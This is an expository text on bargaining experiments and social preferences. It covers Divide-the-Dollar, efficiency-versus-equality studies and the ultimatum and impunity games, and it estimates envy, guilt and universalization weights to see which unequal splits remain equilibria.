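Every exact split in Divide-the-Dollar pays the same total, so an equal split never lowers the players' combined payoff. In *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) studied what happens when an equal split does lower it. Anonymous pairs drawn from 112 participants in Norwich had two minutes to chat and choose one of two or three contracts. If they did not choose the same contract, both got nothing.

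In one set of games, one contract always paid 40 points to the first player and 120 to the second, and another paid the reverse. The third paid both players the same amount, which varied from game to game.

| Equal contract pays each player | Pairs choosing the equal contract | Pairs choosing an unequal contract | Pairs failing to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 points | 95% | 4% | 2% |
| 70 points | 83% | 17% | 0% |
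| 60 points | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| 50 points | 46% | 43% | 11% |
| 40 points | 4% | 85% | 11% |
| 30 points | 7% | 80% | 13% |

Most pairs would give up some of their total earnings for equality. When the equal contract paid 60 points each, pairs that chose it over a contract paying 40 and 120 gave up 40 of a possible 160 points. Nash's solution for self-interested players predicts the unequal contract, because the product of its payoffs is larger (40 × 120 = 4,800, compared with 60 × 60 = 3,600).

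Support for equality fell sharply once the poorer player could do just as well under an unequal contract. Roth and Malouf had found a similar pattern in games played for lottery tickets. In one game, player 1 could have up to 60 tickets and player 2 up to 30, and neither player's tickets reduced the number available to the other. Of 19 pairs, 17 chose 60 and 30, and one chose 30 each.

Envy should also make people resist a contract more as it becomes more unequal. Galeotti and colleagues tested this by keeping the equal contract at 50 points each and the poorer player's pay at 40, while raising the richer player's pay from 70 to 120 and then to 240. The share of pairs who chose the equal contract fell from 71% to 46% and then to 36%. Many players seem to have cared more about the extra money, for themselves or for the pair, than about the growing gap.

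In one of the other games, each pair could choose only between 50 points each and a contract that paid one player 60 and the other 240. Of 56 pairs, 55 chose the unequal contract. The poorer player's utility under that contract is 60 − 180α, where α measures envy, so a player with α above ⅓ would rather have no deal. Yet α is above ⅓ for 70% of people in Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution and for 40% in their later one. Either these participants were much less envious than those distributions imply, or people mind inequality less when it comes with more money for both.

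The result is evidence against the idea that one fixed α describes how people react to every unequal offer, but it does not rule out guilt or a milder dislike of inequality.

### Rock, paper, scissors

When two unequal contracts were available, many pairs found another way to be fair. They played rock-paper-scissors in the chat, typing their moves at an agreed moment, and the winner got the better contract. This happened in 25% of the games with two unequal contracts and accounted for nearly half of the unequal deals in those games. Losers almost always accepted the result, though nothing bound them to do so.

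When a pair used this method for the contracts that paid 40 and 120 points, each player's expected payoff before the game began was 80 points, more than the 50 or 60 each would get from an equal contract. Under universalization, players should use this method if they judge a rule by how it would work for someone who might end up in either position. Under inequity aversion, a fair contest is no better or worse than any other way of reaching 120 and 40.

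Players would have found this much harder to arrange without talking. Van Huyck and colleagues' unlabeled groups, who could not communicate, never arranged anything similar.

Chat did not always help. When only one unequal contract was available, pairs used rock-paper-scissors in 2% of games. Participants seem to have regarded it as a way to choose between two mirror-image contracts rather than as a general way to settle disputes.

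The equal contract was also somewhat more popular overall when there were two unequal contracts than when there was only one. When the equal contract paid 50 points each and the unequal ones paid 40 to one player and 120 to the other, 46% of pairs chose equality with two unequal contracts available and 32% with only one. If a pair's preferences depend only on what each contract pays, removing a contract they would not have chosen should not make them abandon the equal one. Galeotti and colleagues conclude that equality appeals to people partly because it looks like a compromise. This is consistent with equality being a focal point, since focal points can depend on the other options, but not with Nash's solution applied to a fixed utility for each outcome.

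### What outsiders consider fair

Recent studies of outsiders suggest that many people do not think equal splits are fair when one side has more to fall back on. This makes it less likely that stronger players demand less than they could because they believe an equal split is fair.

In *Hard bargains and even splits*, 6,304 people in nine countries judged the morally best way for two others to divide a fixed amount. When the two had to reach an agreement, most judgments favored the person in the stronger bargaining position. When the money was a donation, so that an advantage gave no bargaining power, the judgments instead favored equality or the person who was worse off. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, likewise found that classic bargaining models closely predicted what people considered the best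 split in a negotiation.

Inequity aversion with a fixed α and β does not explain the reversal, because this preference depends on the amounts people receive and not on whether they had to negotiate. A fairness ideal can explain it if the ideal changes with the situation. If players with disagreement payoffs of 40 and 10 cents both thought 65:35 was fair, their ideals would add up to a dollar and draw them toward the standard prediction. Something else, such as a focal point at half, would then have to explain why they are reluctant to use a stronger position.

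However, outsiders have no money at stake. The weaker players in Paris and Tokyo who refused to take less than their partners acted as if they disagreed with the outsiders.

Outsiders' judgments also do not always depend on the size of an advantage. Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, asked 3,025 Americans about everyday situations. In one, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them must climb down into the mud while the other holds the rope. Sam has more bargaining power because he has less to lose if they do nothing. Across such cases, participants thought it more appropriate for the person in Sam's position to ask the other to do the unpleasant job than the reverse, but how much more power that person had made no difference. This may be because participants were judging a request, which someone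 either makes or does not, while people who judge the division of a sum can adjust it by degrees.

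## The ultimatum game and the measured strength of these preferences

Which splits remain equilibria in Divide-the-Dollar depends on how strong people's moral and fairness preferences are. Researchers can learn little about that strength from equal splits. They have learned more from the ultimatum game, in which people often turn down money, and from sets of games that separate different motives. The typical strengths they find would rule out many unequal splits, but not all.

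### What a rejection reveals

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible.

In *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games*, Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025) had 819 people in the United States play the ultimatum game online for 10 cents. Each person made an offer as proposer and also named the lowest offer they would accept as responder. Offers averaged 4.8 cents, and 84% of people offered half. The lowest acceptable offer averaged 4.0 cents, and 49% of people insisted on half.

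The offers reveal little about proposers' motives, since a self-interested proposer might offer half for fear of rejection. A responder, however, does not have to predict what the other player will do. Someone who turns down 3 cents out of 10 knows that this gives up 3 cents, so caution about the other player cannot explain the rejection. The responder either wants something besides money or is following a habit from everyday life, where a reputation for refusing bad offers can be useful.

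When the responder names a minimum acceptable offer in advance, the game closely resembles Divide-the-Dollar. The share the proposer keeps and the responder's minimum act as the two demands, and the deal fails if they add up to more than the amount being divided. But any money left over goes to the responder. A responder who would accept 30 cents of a dollar and is offered 50 receives 50, while a player who asks for 30 in Divide-the-Dollar never gets more than 30. A low minimum therefore costs a self-interested responder nothing, provided the proposer doesn't know about it.

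Every exact split is a Nash equilibrium in the ultimatum game too. If the responder will reject anything below 40 cents, the proposer does best to offer exactly 40, and the responder never has to carry out the threat. Economists usually set most of these equilibria aside, because a self-interested responder, once offered 10 cents, would take it.

### Envy, guilt and universalization together

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe ask which motives could lead someone to reject a positive offer. They use a utility function that combines universalization with envy and guilt:

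u1 = (1 − κ) · π1 + κ · π(x1, x1) − α · max(π2 − π1, 0) − β · max(π1 − π2, 0)

In this version of the ultimatum game, people choose both an offer and the minimum they would accept before they know their role. Doing the same as the other player means choosing the same offer and the same minimum. The main analysis sets guilt to zero, which matters little here because guilt mainly affects what people offer.

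A responder without envy accepts any positive offer at every κ below 1, because universalization alone gives no reason to reject. Suppose a responder with κ = 0.25 is offered 20 cents. The actual payoff is 20 cents from accepting and nothing from rejecting. A higher minimum doesn't improve the hypothetical payoff either, because two people who use the same offer and minimum already share the whole dollar if the offer meets the minimum, and get nothing if it doesn't.

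In Divide-the-Dollar, by contrast, a moral player turns down shares below κ/2. If both players ask for only 10 cents, 80 cents go unclaimed, so asking for half looks morally better. In the ultimatum game, an accepted offer leaves no money unclaimed. We therefore cannot tell from ultimatum game rejections whether someone would refuse a small share in Divide-the-Dollar on universalization grounds.

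Envy does give a reason to reject, because a rejection removes the gap between the players. If every cent counts equally, a responder offered a share m of the dollar accepts when the money outweighs the envy:

(1 − κ)m ≥ α(1 − 2m), or m ≥ α/(1 − κ + 2α)

With α = 0.5, the lowest acceptable offer is 25 cents at κ = 0, 28.6 cents at κ = 0.25 and 33.3 cents at κ = 0.5. Morality raises the minimum because a higher κ puts less weight on actual money, while envy keeps its full weight. This is why Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe describe morality as an amplifier of social preferences.

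The amplification arises because, in the formula, κ reduces the weight on money but not on envy. If κ reduced both, the minimum would stay at 25 cents whatever κ was. The claim that morality makes people reject more offers therefore needs separate evidence.

Universalization also discourages people from demanding more than they would offer. Suppose envy makes someone demand at least 42 cents as responder, but they plan to offer only 35 as proposer. Two people with this plan would never reach a deal. If κ is high enough, the person will choose an offer and a minimum that match. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's participants did offer more on average than they demanded, although fear of rejection could produce the same pattern.

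### Do more moral people reject more?

Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara also gave their participants a questionnaire about moral views. Those with higher scores demanded slightly more as responders but did not offer more as proposers. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite this result as support for their model.

The support is weak, because the questionnaire covers much more than universalization. The link with higher minimum acceptable offers came mainly from concerns about loyalty, authority and purity, rather than care and fairness. In a second experiment, Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara asked some people to do what they thought was morally right. In the ultimatum game, now played for 10 British pence, these people's minimums averaged 3.97 pence, compared with 4.04 pence for people not asked to do so.

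A variant called the impunity game raises a harder problem for the model. In this game, a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing, but the proposer keeps the rest of the money and never learns of the rejection. Rejecting widens the gap between them, so envy gives no reason to reject, and neither does universalization. Yet in the first experiment, the lowest offer people would accept averaged 3.1 cents out of 10, and 32% of people insisted on half.

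Some people evidently refuse to take part in a division they consider wrong, even when refusing harms only themselves. Refusing cost little because only 10 cents was at stake, but the same motive may explain some rejections in the ultimatum game. If so, researchers who attribute every rejection to envy will overestimate α.

### Measuring the three weights

To measure κ, researchers have to separate universalization from concern for the other person. Van Leeuwen and Alger show that a dictator game, where only the giver makes a choice, cannot separate the two.

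Suppose the experimenter triples every cent that a giver passes on, and each player is equally likely to be the giver. An altruist who values the other's money at 0.4 of their own gives everything, because each cent given becomes three cents for the other player, worth 1.2 cents to the altruist. Someone with κ = 0.4 also gives everything, because they imagine receiving three cents in the other role for each cent they give, and 0.4 × 3 is again 1.2. Since both give the same amount, the experimenter cannot infer the motive from the gift.

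Van Leeuwen and Alger used games in which the result depends on both players' choices, and asked people what they expected others to do. Those expectations affect what an altruistic or envious person should choose, but not the payoff a person would get if both players used the same strategy. The 136 participants, mostly students at Tilburg University, played 18 games: six prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first, six trust games, and six small ultimatum games. Everyone made choices for both roles before learning which one they would have.

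Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe re-estimated the preferences of 96 of these people and got results close to the original estimates. They also predicted what each type would do in a dictator game without tripling and in an ultimatum game for 10 euros. The last two columns show those predictions as a share of the money.

| | Share of people | α | β | κ | Gift as dictator | Lowest acceptable offer |
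|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average person** | 100% | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.22 | 13% | 1% |
| **Inequity-averse type** | 29% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 38% | 1% |
| **Mainly moral type** | 33% | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.22 | 10% | 0% |
| **Competitive type** | 38% | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.19 | 0% | 3% |

A negative β means the person likes being ahead. The competitive type therefore likes being ahead and dislikes being behind, while the mainly moral type has no clear feelings about either. Whether a mainly moral type appears may depend on the sample or the method, because van Leeuwen and Alger report that all their types disliked being ahead, being behind, or both.

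The model can explain why both generous and selfish people reject low offers, a pattern that Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite from an earlier experiment by Brañas-Garza and colleagues. The inequity-averse type gives away more than a third of the money as dictator, and the competitive type gives nothing, but both reject some positive offers. However, the inequity-averse type's envy parameter, α, is estimated at 0.13 with a standard error of 0.08, so this type may not be envious at all.

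The predicted minimums are also far too low, at most 3% of the money, compared with about 40% in Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's experiments. One reason is that the people in Tilburg seldom rejected offers. In their most unequal ultimatum game, the responder could accept 15 points while the proposer got 85, or reject and leave both with 10. Rejecting meant giving up only 5 points, yet 81% accepted. If envy had been distributed as Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999, 70% would have rejected.

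The minimum acceptable offer also depends on how the model values money. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe use a logarithmic scale, on which the first few cents are worth much more than later ones, so even a tiny offer is hard to refuse. If every cent counted equally, the competitive type's α and κ would imply a minimum acceptable offer of about 20%.

### Why the estimates of κ differ

Estimates of κ for the average person range from zero to about a quarter. The estimate of zero comes from *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020), in which 96 students in Zurich played a single game. One player cooperates or defects, and the other sees this and responds. Two cooperators get 30 each and two defectors get 10 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 5. Every student chose what to do in both roles.

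When Miettinen and colleagues fitted one preference to all the students, the best estimate of κ was zero. A separate model with only inequity aversion gave α = β = 0.40. They attribute the zero estimate to the fact that about 85% of students answered defection with defection. In a model without envy, the best fit to that behavior has little or no weight on anything but the student's own money.

The payoffs also make moderate morality hard to detect. Consider a student who cooperates as first mover and must decide how to respond to cooperation as second mover. Defecting earns 50 instead of 30, which adds 10 on average because the student has an even chance of moving second. If both players followed that plan, one would get 50 and the other 5, for an average of 27.5. If both returned cooperation instead, each would get 30. The moral gain from returning cooperation is therefore only 2.5, which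 outweighs the 10 from defecting only if κ is at least 0.8.

A student with κ = 0.2 and accurate expectations should cooperate as first mover but always defect as second mover. Only 13 of the 96 students did this. Another 33 cooperated as first mover and copied the other player's choice as second mover, which requires a κ of at least 0.8. A further 32 always defected, which requires a κ of at most 0.125, so no single κ can describe both of these groups.

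The model did better when Miettinen and colleagues let κ vary among four groups of students. Universalization scored highest, at 0.33, on a measure that rewards correct predictions but penalizes a model for allowing too many outcomes. Inequity aversion scored 0.28 on that measure but did better in a more conventional statistical comparison. The estimate of zero is therefore poor evidence that nobody universalizes.

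Van Leeuwen and Alger's model has an advantage here because it includes envy. Someone who refuses to cooperate with a defector may do so to avoid ending up with less, so the refusal need not imply a low κ. Their 18 games also vary the payoffs, which gives moderate morality more chances to affect choices. But the re-estimates in the table exclude people whose individual κ fell below 0 or above 1, and excluding the negative values raises the average.

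A different method gives slightly higher estimates. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024), in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, asked 453 people in Toulouse whether they would take a gain that cost someone else money. In one choice, taking the gain would raise the decider's payoff from 200 to 210 and cut the other person's from 190 to 100. Participants made some choices knowing they were the decider, and other choices knowing only that they had an even chance of being either person.

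Suppose someone has β = 0.05 and κ = 0.1. If they know they are the decider, they weigh a gain of 10 against a guilt of 5 from widening the gap by 100, so they take the money. If they do not know their role, they also imagine losing 90 as the other person, which counts for 9 at κ = 0.1. The total of 14 now exceeds the gain of 10, so they leave the money. Such a change in behavior lets Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimate κ separately from β.

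Among people who chose both with and without knowing their role, selfish choices were 15 percentage points less common when they didn't know it. The difference was 19 points when the instructions described the choice as selling a defective good. The estimate for universalization (κ) was 0.26 with neutral wording and 0.23 with the sale wording, while the estimate for guilt (β) was 0.19 with neutral wording and 0.10 with the sale wording. Describing the choice as a sale therefore seems to have weakened guilt much more than universalization.

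These estimates of κ are too low if some people who know their role still imagine having the other one, because part of their universalization is then measured as guilt. The estimates could also be too high, because the same people always made the known-role choices first, and practice or fatigue may account for some of the change. When Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe compared separate groups under neutral wording, uncertainty about roles reduced selfish choices by only 7 points.

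### Back to Divide-the-Dollar

A value of κ = 0.2 is therefore plausible for an average person. If both players have this degree of morality and otherwise care only about money, the richer player in an unequal equilibrium gets between 62.5 and 90 cents. If they have inequity aversion instead of morality, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.35, the richer player can get anything up to 75 cents.

Shares from 62.5 to 75 cents pass both tests. But if each player has all these preferences at once, the equal split is the only equilibrium. This is a calculation from the definitions, not a published finding.

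To derive it, suppose the richer player gets a and the poorer player gets m = 1 − a. The poorer player's utility is m − α(1 − 2m). Asking for half would break the deal and leave only the hypothetical payoff, worth κ/2. The poorer player therefore stays if:

m − α(1 − 2m) ≥ κ/2, or m ≥ (κ/2 + α)/(1 + 2α)

The richer player's utility is (1 − κ)a − β(2a − 1). By asking for half, that player would get ½ in both the actual and the hypothetical case, but would still be ahead by a − ½, because the poorer player gets no more than before. If κ + β is below 1, the richer player stays if:

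(1 − κ)a − β(2a − 1) ≥ ½ − β(a − ½), or a ≥ (1 − β)/(2(1 − κ − β))

With κ = 0.2, α = 0.5 and β = 0.35, the poorer player needs at least 30 cents and the richer player at least 72.2. These minimums add up to more than a dollar, so no unequal split satisfies both.

Guilt on its own has no effect on the equilibrium splits, but it can change them when combined with a moral preference. At a 70:30 split with κ = 0.2 and no guilt, the richer player gets a utility of 56 from keeping the demand for 70 and 50 from asking for half. Guilt of β = 0.35 subtracts 14 from the first number and 7 from the second, leaving 42 and 43, so the player now prefers to ask for half. Guilt makes the extra 20 cents less enjoyable, so the moral objection is now strong enough to change the player's choice.

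Any κ above zero also removes the equilibria in which envious players both demand too much and get nothing, for the same reason it removes the one in which self-interested players both demand the whole dollar.

With κ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the result holds only if the guilt weight β is above 0.3. At Fehr and Schmidt's value of 0.25, splits with a larger share of 68.2 to 70 cents remain equilibria. Combining their numbers with a separate estimate of κ also risks counting the same behavior twice, since they attributed all fair behavior to envy and guilt. The Tilburg estimates avoid this problem because all three weights were estimated together. The next table applies the two conditions to pairs of players with the same preferences.

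| Preferences of both players | κ | α | β | Richer player's share in unequal equilibria, in cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalization only | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 62.5 to 90 |
| Inequity aversion only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 | Up to 75 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | None |
| Average person in Tilburg | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.01 | 63.9 to 80.5 |
| Inequity-averse type | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 75 to 79.4 |
| Mainly moral type | 0.22 | −0.02 | −0.08 | 62.8 to 90.6 |
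| Competitive type | 0.19 | 0.28 | −0.30 | 58.6 to 76 |

The last four rows are approximate, because the Tilburg estimates assume that extra money is worth less the more a person has, while the two conditions treat every cent as equally valuable. Some unequal splits survive for every one of these pairs, though the inequity-averse pair comes close to having none, and would have none if its α were 0.25 instead of 0.13.

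A 75:25 split is an equilibrium for every pairing of the three types, whichever type gets the larger share, but 55:45 is not an equilibrium for any pairing. Yet people in the same position rarely divide money 75:25. If the estimates are roughly right, these preferences do not rule out that split, so something else, such as a focal point at half, must help explain why people avoid it.
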